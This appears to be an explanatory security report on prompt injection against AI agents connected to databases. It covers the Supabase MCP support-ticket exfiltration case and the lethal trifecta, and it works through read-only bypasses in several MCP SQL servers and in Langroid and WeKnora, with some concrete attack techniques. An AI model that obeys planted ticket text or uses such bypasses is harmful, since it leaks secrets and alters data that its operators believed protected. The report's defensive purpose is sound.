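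Supabase's and General Analysis's accounts are compatible, though they appear to conflict. General Analysis had written that `service_role` bypasses all row-level security protections. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the company's reply that September, denies that MCP bypasses row-level security and says the protections "remain fully enforced". MCP adds no way around the rules, and a server that connected under a restricted role would be subject to them. Supabase adds that an MCP server may run at a higher privilege, and that this one did. Its denial is accurate about the protocol, but row-level security would not have protected a company's tokens in this setup.

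Row-level security is more useful than Pomerium's conclusion that it can protect data from honest users but not from a confused agent with too many privileges. The attacker was a dishonest user, and the restrictions on `anon` forced them to go through somebody else's agent. Row-level security would have kept the agent from reading the tokens too if it had used the support worker's role, which had no access to them. The agent could still have copied other customers' messages into the attacker's ticket, since support staff read and answer everyone's tickets. But that leak would have been much smaller, exposing only the support system instead of the whole database.

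### The lethal trifecta

Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection and named it after SQL injection. About three weeks before writing about the Supabase demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the combination of capabilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control;
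- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

Many attacks of this kind require the user to have connected several MCP servers, each supplying a different part. Supabase's server supplied all three parts by itself, as Willison points out, and GitHub's had earlier. With GitHub's server, an attacker could file a public issue, and the agent could read it, look in private code repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

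A single SQL tool, `execute_sql`, is enough for this attack. It can read the private `integration_tokens` table and the `support_messages` table, which strangers write to. It can also insert rows into `support_messages`, where customers can see them on the website. In an application like this, untrusted text can enter through any table that outsiders can write to, and private data could leak through any table they can read. A database that serves both customers and staff usually has tables of both kinds.

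The trifecta is a useful concept mainly because removing any one part prevents the theft. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He says the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. No vendor can do this for tools that a user has combined.

Supabase's reply credits Willison with the idea but restates it "in technical terms" as a language model, autonomous tool calls and access to sensitive data. This version leaves out untrusted content and a way to send data out. Under it, an agent would be equally dangerous whether or not strangers could write to it, and there would be no reason to think that blocking the way out would help. Willison's version is therefore the better guide to configuring a server.

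### What read-only mode removes

A developer can put Supabase's server into read-only mode. According to Supabase, `execute_sql` then runs under a PostgreSQL user that cannot write, and the server disables eleven other tools that make changes, including one that deploys new functions (programs that run on Supabase's servers).

In read-only mode, the agent in the ticket attack could still read the tokens, but the database would reject the insert, so the attacker would find nothing new on the ticket page. Willison describes this as removing one leg of the trifecta. Unlike a warning to the model, read-only mode works even if the model obeys the attacker completely, provided the mode doesn't have the kind of flaw found in some other database servers.

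However, read-only mode doesn't restore row-level security. According to a review on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the read-only user is named `supabase_read_only_user`. A setup script for self-hosted Supabase databases grants that user permission to read all data and exempts it from row-level security. On a database set up this way, the agent can still read the same secrets.

The agent may also have other ways to send data out. Willison warns that any tool able to make a web request can carry stolen data, whether it calls an API, loads an image or offers the user a link to click. The data can be included in the URL, and whoever runs the site receives it. If a developer connects Supabase in read-only mode but gives the agent write access to GitHub, the agent can't write stolen data to the database but can still write it to GitHub. Planted text can also falsify the agent's answer, as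 it did in the Lisbon experiments, even if the agent has no way to send data out.

Read-only mode is also optional. At the time of the demonstration, Supabase's documentation described its sample configuration as read-only and limited to one project "by default", but a developer who wrote a different configuration got neither limit. By July 2026, developers set both limits in the server's web address. The Supabase dashboard adds them automatically, but the sample configuration in the server's setup instructions omits both. Without the project limit, the agent can reach every project in the account, so an attack may affect databases unrelated to support tickets.

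### Supabase's reply

In its September 2025 reply, Supabase admits that its first reaction was to dispute the way General Analysis had set up the server. It then accepted that many of its users are "vibe coders", who build software largely by prompting an AI, and that they often work alone, without a security team, directly on the database their customers use.

Supabase also states in its reply that nobody had reported a leak of any customer's data through MCP. This matters because the demonstration involved an invented company. But such a leak could be hard to notice, because both SQL statements come from an authorised account and the developer who triggers them has asked for nothing unusual. Supabase is also right that the weakness affects any connection that lets a model make repeated calls on private data, not just its own product or MCP.

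Before the reply, Supabase had tried to make the model more resistant to injected commands. Its server wrapped query results in an instruction not to follow any commands inside them. The company tested this on less capable models, which it considered easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

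The wrapper is attractive because it adds almost no overhead and reaches the model with every result. But it is still a rule in a prompt, like those that failed in the Lisbon experiments. Two of the weaker models in those experiments failed to carry out the most complicated attack through error rather than resistance, so Supabase's tests on less capable models are less reassuring than they may appear.

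Supabase's main recommendation is therefore never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live data of a running service. It suggests using a development database, a separate branch or an anonymised copy instead. This removes the private data from the trifecta. It works reliably when a developer wants help designing tables or testing a feature, but it can't help with the request in the demonstration, because seeing the latest tickets requires the live database. Anonymising a copy must remove secrets such as integration tokens as well as names and addresses, and it may leave planted instructions in the ticket text.

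For those who must connect to real data, Supabase recommends read-only mode and a human check of every tool call, although it predicts in its reply that users will tire of approving them. In the same reply, it points developers who control the whole system, including the model, to CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

### The case against a 99% defence

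Some security fixes are certain to work when applied correctly, Willison argues in a note from June 2025, and prepared statements are one example because they stop SQL injection completely. If a developer forgets one, somebody can report the mistake, and correcting it makes the protection complete again. Willison is answering people who often argue that no security fix is certain to work, so a warning that reduces the risk might seem worth having even if it sometimes fails. If the defences against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, Willison argues, nothing people do online with relational databases would be safe.

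Small failure rates add up over repeated attempts, as with the one-in-500 leak rate in Naik and colleagues' tests, and here the attacker chooses how many attempts to make. If each malicious ticket has an independent 1% chance of getting past a warning, 69 tickets give about an even chance of at least one success. The attempts may not be independent, but that doesn't necessarily help the defender. If one wording works nearly every time, an attacker who finds it can use it against every company with the same set-up.

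Willison's "100%" is slightly too strong for actual software. In 2024 he reported on research by Paul Gerste, who found that a value more than four gigabytes long could overflow its field in some PostgreSQL client libraries and become part of the next message to the database. This exception still supports the broader argument, because the fault had a definite cause and limiting the size of requests prevents the attack, while there may be no comparable line of code to correct when a model obeys a planted ticket.

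The argument is more persuasive against relying on a probabilistic defence as the boundary around valuable data than against adding one to slow attackers down. In the ticket case, developers also had better options than the warning. A role without write permission would have blocked the insert every time, and a role without access to `integration_tokens` would have done the same for the read. Neither role would prevent the injection itself, but each meets Willison's standard for the action it forbids.

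### Changes since September 2025

Supabase's reply promised five improvements. By December 2026 it had delivered several of them, at least in part.

| Promised in September 2025 | Later state |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted MCP server | Available, with fewer tools |
| Isolated branches for experiments | Available on paid plans, still experimental |
| Server that uses existing user permissions | Available as a separate package |
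| Access tokens with limited permissions | Available for the MCP server |
| "Production mode" to lock down risky actions | Not in the setup guide of May 2026 |

The separate package addresses the cause of the leak most directly. It connects an app's users through PostgREST, the program behind Supabase's web API, so it can apply the app's existing permissions and row-level security rules. An agent working for a customer would see only that customer's rows, as long as the developer didn't give it a `service_role` key.

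In October 2025 Supabase also launched a version of the main server that it hosts itself, and users could connect by signing in through a browser. Signing in gave the agent either all permissions or none, a limitation the company acknowledged and said it was working to remove. Version 0.8.0, which the tracking site NewReleases dates to April 30, 2026, added a notice about row-level security to the results an agent gets when it lists the tables. The notice may prompt a developer to protect a table that customers can reach, but it cannot restrict an agent whose role is exempt from row-level security.

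In August 2026 Supabase introduced central access control for companies that use Claude with the identity service Okta. Every query now runs with the Supabase account permissions of the employee who asked for it, such as those of a developer or a read-only member. These permissions don't necessarily match the database roles in the ticket demonstration. The change prevents a junior employee from gaining an owner's access through the agent. It would not have protected the tokens if the developer had permission to read them, because the attacker was using that same permission.

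The same month, Supabase began testing limited access tokens with a small group. The tokens didn't work with the MCP server at first, but they did by December. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* explains that a token can now restrict an agent to particular projects and tools, and that new tokens from the dashboard have such limits by default. Developers can still create a token with full access, which also covers any project they join later.

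A token with limited permissions could keep a hijacked agent from deploying functions or opening another project's database. But the permission for `execute_sql` covers a project's whole database and can't be set for each table. If the tickets and the secret tokens are in the same database, a developer still needs a restricted database role to let the agent read the tickets but not the secret tokens.

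## Read-only database tools that could still write

Supabase's read-only mode runs an agent's queries under a database user that cannot write. Many other MCP servers connect under a role that can write and try to enforce read-only access in their own code, by inspecting each query or running it inside a restricted transaction. Since 2025, security researchers have found ways past such restrictions in several servers. These flaws matter because an operator may connect a "read-only" server to a live database, believing that a hijacked agent could at worst read from it.

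The best-documented case is Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, which the company published as an example for other developers. It let an agent list tables, inspect their structure and run queries through a free-text tool. The monitoring company Datadog explained the server's flaw in its Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025).

### How a query could leave its transaction

A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all. A program opens the transaction, sends its commands, and then either commits, which makes the changes permanent, or rolls back, which discards them. If the program declares the transaction read-only, PostgreSQL will refuse commands inside it that would change stored data.

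The reference server handled each call in five steps.

1. It borrowed an open database connection from a shared pool.
2. It told PostgreSQL to begin a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the model's SQL string to PostgreSQL unchanged.
4. It returned the resulting rows to the model.
5. It rolled back the transaction and put the connection back in the pool.

If the model's string was a single command to delete every table, PostgreSQL returned an error. Having the database block writes is sound in principle, because the engine detects them itself and the server's developer doesn't have to list the commands that write.

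The flaw was in the third step. The server used a library function that accepts several SQL statements in one string, which PostgreSQL then runs in order. Because the command that closes a transaction is itself an SQL statement, a string could close the read-only transaction with its first statement and delete a table with its second. When the server tried to roll back in the fifth step, PostgreSQL only warned that no transaction was open.

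Datadog Security Labs classifies this as SQL injection. Although the tool exists to run any query, the developer had written trusted commands before and after the query, and the model's text was supposed to stay between them. PostgreSQL received all of it over one connection and as the same kind of command, so the model's text could also include the developer's closing command.

In Datadog's example, a customer tells a company's chatbot that a database migration is under way and asks it to run a string exactly as written, which would delete data. An attacker could also plant the same request in a database row. If the database role has permission to delete, only the model's judgement can prevent the deletion in either case.

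The AI assistant in pgAdmin, a program for administering PostgreSQL databases, also had a flaw that let writes run outside a read-only transaction, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The pgAdmin developers fixed the flaw in version 9.16.

### One statement per call

Datadog's patch sends the model's SQL as a prepared statement. The model still writes the whole template, and the list of values is empty, so the usual protection doesn't apply. The patch relies instead on PostgreSQL preparing only one statement at a time. If the string contains two, the engine rejects it before running either.

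An attacker could still send only the command that closes the transaction. That would accomplish little, because the string would contain nothing else to run, and the server would open a new read-only transaction for the next call.

The rule is more dependable than searching for semicolons, which separate SQL statements. A semicolon can also appear harmlessly inside a customer's message or a comment, so a program that searches for them has to work out which ones PostgreSQL would treat as separators. With a prepared statement, PostgreSQL identifies the separators itself, using the same parser it uses to run the query.

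Some later servers have adopted the rule. One server listed on Glama sends all of the model's SQL through PostgreSQL's extended query protocol, which accepts only one statement per request, and its documentation cites the reference server's flaw as the reason. According to its notes, another server on Glama has the same protection and scans the query text only to return errors quickly.

### Six months from first report to fix

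Anthropic received its first report of the flaw eight days after releasing the server.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
| November 27, 2024 | A researcher reports it through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing flaws |
| April 1, 2025 | Datadog, unaware of the first report, submits its own with a patch |
| April 9, 2025 | Zed Industries, which maintains its own version, receives the patch and releases it |
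| May 29, 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the server |
| July 10, 2025 | Anthropic marks the server as deprecated |
| August 21, 2025 | Datadog publishes its analysis |

Zed Industries released the fix on the day it received the patch, while Anthropic took 183 days from the first report to correct its source code. The correction didn't reach most users because Anthropic never published a fixed package. Anyone who installed the server from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, still got the flawed version 0.6.2.

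When Datadog published its analysis, that package still had about 21,000 downloads a week, and its Docker version had another 1,000. These figures show that archiving a project doesn't remove it from use. A developer who copied the installation command from an old tutorial might never have seen the page with the warning. The figures don't measure how many databases were exposed, because one installation may download the package many times and some users may have connected it only to test data.

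### What a restricted role would have prevented

The deletion in Datadog's example required both a string that escaped the transaction and a database role with permission to delete tables. Datadog recommends a restricted role whether or not the server is patched. If the role can only read, PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions when it receives the second statement and rejects the deletion, even outside a read-only transaction.

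In the invented shop with 40 tables, what a `run_sql` call can do depends heavily on the role. The table below counts the pairs of operation and database table that the call could use, first while the read-only transaction is working and then after a query has escaped it.

| Database role | Read-only transaction works | Query escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 3 tables | 3 | 3 |
| Reads all 40 tables, changes 12 | 40 | 76 |
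| Reads and changes all 40 tables | 40 | 160 |

The flaw adds no pairs under the narrowest role, but under the other two it restores every write permission that the operator thought the server had removed.

A restricted role would not have solved a second problem in the reference server. Opening a database connection takes time, so the server kept connections open and reused them across calls. PostgreSQL attaches certain settings to each connection, including a time limit for queries, and even a restricted role can change many of them. Once a caller had escaped the transaction, any change it made to these settings stayed in effect for the next caller to use that connection.

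Datadog demonstrated this by cutting the time limit to one millisecond. Almost every later query on that connection failed, including other people's. The server discarded a connection only after it had been idle for 10 seconds, so the disruption could last much longer on a busy service than on a quiet one. One visitor could disrupt a public chatbot that used the server for everyone else, while a developer running the server on their own laptop would disrupt only their own work.

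The patch therefore also closes the connection after every call. The one-statement rule would already have stopped Datadog's example, because PostgreSQL undoes a settings change when it rolls back the transaction that contained it. But certain locks remain after a rollback, and closing the connection releases them. The drawback is that each call has to open a new connection.

A server can also keep its connections open and clean them between calls. In one of the later servers on Glama, the developers found that a caller could switch off the query time limit for every later user of a connection, because the server committed its transactions and so made the change last. The server now has PostgreSQL discard all settings and temporary tables after each query.

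Leftover connection settings can also expose data. Some applications that serve many companies from one database store the current company's identity as a setting on the connection, and their row-level security rules check each row against it. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) warns that if the setting outlasts the request, the next company to use the connection may see the previous company's rows. Vivek, founder of the database dashboard company Draxlr, recommends a setting that expires with the transaction. This prevents accidental mix-ups but is weaker against hostile SQL, because a role that can run any query may be able to change the setting. Giving each company its own database role avoids the problem, because the company's identity then comes from the login.

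### Checks on how a query begins

Four later flaws show other ways a server's own checks can fail. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Server | Main check | What the check missed | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuteAutomation (CVE-2025-59333) | First word of the query | Later statements, functions with side effects | None listed |
| ProxySQL (CVE-2026-48774) | First word, plus a denylist | Later statements that used unlisted commands | 3.0.9 and 4.0.9 |
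| AWS Postgres server (CVE-2026-85787) | Denylist | Functions equivalent to blocked commands | 1.1.7 |
| Postgres MCP Pro (CVE-2026-85620) | Parser with an allowlist | Function names in some positions | None by September 5, 2026 |

The `read_query` tool in ExecuteAutomation's server had the simplest check. It accepted any string that began with SELECT. *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of open-source flaws, credits the security researcher Liran Tal with finding two problems. The first was that the database library accepted several statements in one call, as the reference server's did, but the check applied only to the first statement. Node.js Security traces a similar bypass in another MCP server to the same assumption that one call to the library would run one query.

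Even if the server allowed only one statement, a SELECT statement could still call functions that do more than fetch data. A function might run a procedure that updates a table, or perform an administrative task such as ending another user's connection. In Tal's test, a query that began with SELECT stopped another user's long-running query. Tal could also list the queries running on the server, which may contain private data.

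A restricted role only partly protects against these two attacks. PostgreSQL normally lets an unprivileged role end only its own connections and read only its own queries. If a chatbot serves all its visitors under one role, this restriction doesn't protect them from each other.

The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10, based on a high impact on confidentiality and availability but none on integrity, the protection of data from unauthorised changes. This probably understates the danger, since a second statement could also write data if the role had permission.

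### Denylists and the commands they omit

ProxySQL is a program that passes queries from applications to their databases. Its MCP tool for MySQL databases was named `run_sql_readonly`. Sawicki, the researcher who reported the tool's flaw, attributes it in *CVE-2026-48774* to a combination of choices. The tool checked that the query began with a permitted keyword and contained nothing from a list of dangerous phrases. It then sent the original string over a connection that allowed several statements at once.

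The list omitted commands that rename tables, lock them, change settings or end other connections. Any of these could follow a harmless first statement. Sawicki renamed a table this way on three official releases and checked the database directly each time to confirm that the name had changed.

ProxySQL returned only the first statement's result, so the agent and anyone reading its tool log saw an ordinary successful read. The only sign of a problem was an error on the next call, because the connection still held unread results. To detect such an attack, an operator would have needed to log the full SQL strings or the changes in the database, not just the tool's replies.

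An attacker might not have needed a model. If an operator had switched on ProxySQL's MCP feature, left its access token empty and exposed it to the network, anyone who could reach it could call the tool. According to *CVE-2026-48774 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the permissions of the database account that the operator had configured limited the damage.

Published sources disagree on which versions are affected, which can confuse anyone checking an installation. Sawicki lists 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, while NVD lists 3.0.0 to 3.0.8. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) includes releases from the 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0 series, so the other two each seem to cover only part of the range.

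A longer denylist can still be incomplete. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes an MCP server for PostgreSQL that is read-only by default and had a more elaborate list. Based on the differences between versions, HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* explains that the list blocked the command that changes a connection's settings but missed a built-in function that does the same thing. Version 1.1.7 blocked that function and others that make the database server contact other machines. It also began to recognise alternative spellings that PostgreSQL accepts for blocked names.

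HOL adds that the missed function could defeat row-level security by switching off a particular setting. That seems too strong, because with the setting off, PostgreSQL returns an error instead of the rows if a rule would have hidden any of them. But the function could still change other settings that the operator thought were protected.

AWS released the corrected version on June 25, 2026, and disclosed the flaw 71 days later, on September 4. Operators who updated routinely already had the fix by then. Five days after the disclosure, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that the same versions could also let a query run operating-system commands if the database role had enough privileges.

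Both denylists are flawed for the same reason. PostgreSQL and MySQL each have hundreds of commands and functions, extensions add more, and whoever writes a denylist has to find every dangerous one in every form the engine accepts. Any that they miss will get through. With an allowlist, an omission blocks a harmless query instead, which users can notice and report.

### An allowlist with a gap

Postgres MCP Pro, from Crystal DBA, had the most careful design of the four. In its restricted mode, it parsed each query into a syntax tree, allowed only the node types and functions on its approved lists, and ran the query in a read-only transaction. None of this depended on how the query began or on recognising dangerous words.

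In June 2026 George Chen reported on GitHub that the server didn't check every function call. SQL allows a function to appear in several positions within a query. The server checked function names against its allowlist in one position but not in another, where the parser labeled the call differently. The allowlist correctly omitted a function that reads files on the database server's machine, but the server didn't apply the list when that function appeared in the unchecked position.

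In Chen's test, the read-only transaction still blocked an attempt to create a table, but it allowed the file to be read because reading a file doesn't change the database. A more restricted database role could have prevented this, since PostgreSQL lets only superusers (roles exempt from permission checks) and roles with a specific permission read such files. Chen tested with PostgreSQL's default superuser and considers that choice common.

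OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10. The severity would be far lower for an installation with a restricted role, because the function would return an error.

Chen had tried to report the flaw privately, but the company's email address rejected the message and its GitHub project had no private reporting channel, so the details were public from June. *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026) reports that, as of September 5, a fix was awaiting review and had not been released. For those three months, an operator's most practical remedy was to change the database role.

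### Eighteen of nineteen servers

The penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand looked for such flaws systematically. In July 2026 Hildebrand reported read-only bypasses in 14 SQL MCP servers, including the official one for the database MariaDB. Vivek summarises the findings and sorts the causes into three groups:

- denylists that omitted dangerous commands, including one that can change a database user's password;
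- validation that let through several statements, or a write nested inside a statement that looked like a read;
- tools that pasted their arguments into SQL, which allowed classic SQL injection.

The second group includes a problem that the one-statement rule can't solve. PostgreSQL allows a single statement to change rows and then read the result, so a statement that writes can pass for a query. A read-only transaction blocks this because the engine checks what each part of the statement does.

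Tools in the third group may look typed but accept free text by accident. If a tool pastes a table name into a query, the argument can contain any SQL that fits there. A placeholder cannot stand for a table name, so the server has to check the name against a list of real tables.

By September the count had risen. The conference talk *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)* (Hildebrand, 2026) reports flaws in 18 of 19 servers, each found within 30 minutes. Its abstract gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that a visitor could use to change product prices or other users' passwords.

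The abstract doesn't explain how Hildebrand chose the 19 servers, so 18 out of 19 can't be used to estimate the rate among all SQL servers. A flaw in a server also doesn't mean that every database behind it was writable, since that depended on the role. How quickly the flaws were found matters more than the proportion, because finding them didn't take months of specialist work and an attacker could have looked for them just as quickly.

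Akamai, a web security company, found some of the same weaknesses in MCP servers for the analytics database Apache Pinot and for Alibaba's database service. It attributes them to familiar errors, including unsanitised input in SQL queries and missing authentication. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

### Dividing the work between tool, transaction and role

Inline comments could get a forbidden statement past the read-only check in AWS's MySQL server. AWS now describes that read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard". AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) says that the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin on the PostgreSQL server, likewise calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control".

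The database role should determine which data an agent may use, because PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions against the tables a statement touches, not the statement's wording. For read-only use, AWS recommends a dedicated role that can only connect to the database and read the schemas (groups of tables) the agent needs. It warns against using a superuser, which can bypass row-level security, read stored credentials and end other users' sessions.

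Access to a whole schema may still be too broad if it holds, for instance, both support tickets and secret tokens. PostgreSQL can grant access to individual tables or columns, so an administrator could let an agent see an order's status but not the customer's address.

Vivek is nearly right to argue that a role with only read permission cannot write, whatever SQL it runs, but PostgreSQL functions are an exception. A developer can define a function that runs with its owner's permissions, and by default any role may call a new function. A reporting function that also updates a table could therefore write on behalf of a role that has no write permission. An administrator has to revoke access to such functions or check what they do.

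A read-only transaction covers that gap, because it forbids the write even when it happens inside a function. It also protects an operator who has accidentally given the role too many permissions. But it only blocks changes to the database and, according to the documentation of one of the servers on Glama, does not prevent every side effect. A function that reads a file, ends a connection or contacts another machine may still work.

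The guarantee also depends on the server keeping the query inside the transaction, so the tool should enforce the one-statement rule. AWS and Vivek also suggest making transactions read-only by default for the role. This helps if a developer forgets to open a read-only transaction, but a PostgreSQL session can override the default, so it doesn't replace withholding write permissions. A session can also override a query time limit set on the role.

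Checks on the query's text are useful in smaller ways. They can reject a mistaken write before it reaches the database and return a clear error so the model can correct the query. Even an incomplete denylist can also help detect attacks. Vivek suggests alerting staff when a server rejects a denylisted command or a string with several statements, since an attacker looking for a gap is likely to cause many such rejections.

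An operator who needs both reads and writes can put them in separate tools. The server on Glama that warns about side effects offers a separate read-only tool, so that an application can run reads automatically and ask the user to approve writes. This split is only reliable if the read-only tool uses a database role that cannot write. Otherwise, a flaw in that tool would let writes through without approval.

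### What a working read-only tool still exposes

Even a flawless read-only tool can return anything its database role is allowed to read. In the invented shop, the website's role can read all 40 tables. Willison called the risk of connecting a read-only server to a database "enormous".

A role described as "least-privileged" can still have broad read access. The same Glama server's documentation recommends a least-privileged role and gives as an example one with PostgreSQL's built-in permission to read all data. That role is limited in that it can't write, but a hijacked agent could use it to read every table, including any that hold passwords or tokens.

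Vivek recommends limiting the number of rows per query, which slows a theft but doesn't prevent it. If the shop's server returned at most 1,000 rows per query, an agent could still collect all 200,000 orders in 200 queries. The limit works better with a cap on the number of queries per user, because the theft then takes long enough for somebody to notice. Neither limit protects a secret that fits in one row, such as an administrator's password or an integration token.

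## Langroid and the path from a SQL query to the database server

Langroid is an open-source Python framework for building LLM applications. Its SQLChatAgent answers questions by running SQL that a model writes. In 2026 a researcher used it to start a program on the machine hosting the database, and Langroid's developers then restricted the SQL the agent could run. By early July, two more reports had each described a way around the latest restriction.

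### SQL features that reach outside the tables

Database engines can read files and start programs because administrators need to move large amounts of data. If the shop receives a supplier's price list with two million rows, inserting them one by one is slow, so an administrator can use a SQL command to load the file straight from the server's disk. PostgreSQL can also run a program from a SQL command and load its output, for instance to unpack a compressed file while loading it.

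In each engine, only accounts with particular permissions can use such features. OSV's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), the record of the first Langroid flaw, gives examples from three engines.

| Engine | What unlocks the feature | What SQL can then do |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | A built-in permission to run server programs | Start programs on the server |
| MySQL | The FILE privilege | Read and write files on the server |
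| Microsoft SQL Server | An optional command-running procedure | Run operating-system commands |

PostgreSQL has a separate permission for reading server files, which superusers have automatically. This permission is independent of table permissions, so a role can have full control of an orders table and still be unable to open a file on the server.

The engine opens files and starts programs under its own operating-system account. PostgreSQL won't run as root, the Unix administrator account, so an attacker who starts a program through it doesn't immediately control the machine. But the engine's account owns the files that hold every database on that server. A program running under that account can copy or alter those files, and database roles and row-level security rules don't restrict it.

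Attackers used this route in a 2026 intrusion that involved no AI. The security company Huntress investigated the intrusion, and *Oracle SQL Injection Attack Enables Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attackers began with classic SQL injection in a public web application, then used built-in features of an Oracle database to take control of the operating system. *Toolkit Hidden Inside Oracle Database Evades Endpoint Tools* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they compiled their tools inside the database and stored them there as database objects.

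### From a chat message to a program on the server

A SQL agent can expose the same features to anyone who can influence the model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-382* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first Langroid flaw and includes the original report. The reporter connected SQLChatAgent to PostgreSQL as the engine's default superuser, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. A chat message described the task as an integration test and gave the model disguised SQL to run. The agent ran the SQL, and PostgreSQL started a harmless command that prints the name of the current operating-system account.

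This was direct injection, but text planted in a database row could have asked for the same thing.

The flaw's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 assumes that the attacker needs no account and no help from another user, and that the agent connects to the database under a powerful role. If the agent had connected under a role that could only read three tables, PostgreSQL would have refused to start the program.

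Langroid's developers released a fix, version 0.63.0, on May 27, 2026. It added two checks that run before a query reaches the database. The first was a denylist of 17 text patterns, most of them names of dangerous features. The second parsed each statement to identify its type and allowed only SELECT, as LangShield's query filter did. Operators can switch off both checks if they trust everyone who can influence the agent.

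The reported attack used the PostgreSQL command that starts a program, which the fix blocked both because it is not a SELECT and because it was on the denylist.

### Why a SELECT can read a server file

A day after the release, a researcher using the name tonghuaroot reported a gap in the denylist, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-50180*. The list included some PostgreSQL functions that read files or list directories but omitted others that do much the same. NVD's *CVE-2026-50180* confirms that queries using the omitted functions passed both checks under Langroid's default settings.

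A SELECT statement returns rows of values, which can come straight from a table or from functions. For example, a query might call a function to return each customer's name in capital letters. Some built-in functions take the name of a file and return its contents as text, and a query can call those too. The parser treats both queries as SELECT statements that call a function. Neither changes a table, so a read-only transaction would allow both.

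In a test described in OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026), the researcher put a marker file in PostgreSQL's data directory and wrote five queries using functions that Langroid's checks omitted. The checks allowed all five, and one query returned the marker file's contents from a running database. The checks depend only on the query's text, so the researcher did not use a model. The test therefore does not measure how readily a model would write such a query.

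A real agent would add the file's contents to the conversation as an ordinary query result, and the model could repeat them to the user. The files at risk include those that hold the engine's configuration, saved database passwords and the private keys for its encrypted connections. An attacker who obtains a saved password and can reach the database over the network may be able to log in without the agent.

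The test used a superuser role, as the first demonstration had. The advisory argues that self-managed PostgreSQL installations often give the agent such a role, though it offers no figures. Wiz recommends a non-superuser role, saying the file-reading function could then read only PostgreSQL's data directory. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't let an ordinary role call that function at all, so the protection is stronger than Wiz suggests.

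### A better pattern and another bypass

The researcher suggested two fixes to Langroid's developers. The first replaced the individual function names with a pattern that matched families of related names. The second examined the function calls in the parsed query, where differences in spacing, comments and capitalization no longer matter. According to the advisory, the first was enough to close the immediate gap, and version 0.64.0 adopted it.

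According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54760*, the third flaw arose because the new pattern matched function calls only when they were written a certain way, while PostgreSQL accepts the same calls in other forms. A query using one of those forms was still a SELECT and still read the file. Version 0.65.1 checks function names in the parsed query instead, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760*.

| Flaw | Severity | What got through | Fixed version |
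|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25879 | 9.8 | Any SQL, including commands that start programs | 0.63.0 |
| CVE-2026-50180 | 8.7 | File functions missing from the denylist | 0.64.0 |
| CVE-2026-54760 | 9.3 | The same kind of function, written differently | 0.65.1 |

The scores don't reliably show which flaw was worse. The first score uses an older version of the scoring system. The third score is higher than the second because it includes harm to the integrity and availability of data, although both flaws let an attacker read files. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56062 · Pypi · Langroid* reproduces part of the third report, which proposed a rating of "High" and specifically not "Critical".

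The public records could also mislead operators about which version was safe. OSV's record of the first flaw appeared on June 1 and lists 0.63.0 as the fix, but the gap in that version had been reported four days earlier. Operators who installed 0.63.0 would still have been exposed to file reading.

Langroid's denylist also had to cover several database engines. It missed a SQL Server feature that can query other servers, and a variant of the SQLite command that opens another database file. By default, the allowlist of statement types still rejected that variant.

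### WeKnora's seven checks

WeKnora, Tencent's framework for searching and analysing documents, had a far more thorough validator. Its agent could call a tool that ran SQL on a PostgreSQL database. OSV's *GHSA-pcwc-3fw3-8cqv* (2026) records that an attacker could get past the tool's restrictions in January 2026. Tencent fixed that flaw in version 0.2.5. By version 0.2.11, every query had to pass seven checks, which Kodem's *CVE-2026-30860* lists.

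1. The query is within a length limit and has no null bytes.
2. PostgreSQL's grammar can parse it.
3. It is a single statement.
4. The statement is a SELECT.
5. Its nested parts contain no forbidden functions or subqueries.
6. It uses only approved tables.
7. Its text matches none of a list of suspicious patterns.

The flaw was in the fifth check, while the other six worked as designed. A parser turns a query into a tree, in which a function call may be nested inside several layers of expressions. The validator was supposed to follow every branch, but it had no code for two kinds of expression that group several values together. It skipped the contents of these expressions and so missed any function calls inside them.

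OSV's *CVE-2026-30860* (2026) describes how an attacker could get from there to remote code execution. The unchecked functions could read and write files on the server, and PostgreSQL can load program code from a file. The published demonstration took 12 queries, each of which passed the other checks because it was a single SELECT statement that named an approved table.

The demonstration's system prompt told the agent to pass on whatever tool input the user provided, and the reporter recommended a model with few safety restrictions. An ordinary assistant might have refused. The database role must also have had elevated privileges, because an ordinary role can't write server files or change the engine's configuration. OSV rates the flaw 9.9, assuming the attacker has a basic account, while Kodem rates it 10.0, assuming no account.

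Tencent fixed the flaw in version 0.2.12, and OSV published its record of it on March 7, 2026. The recommended measures include inspecting the expressions the validator skipped and revoking the database user's right to run administrative functions. Revoking that right would have protected the server even while the validator had a gap.

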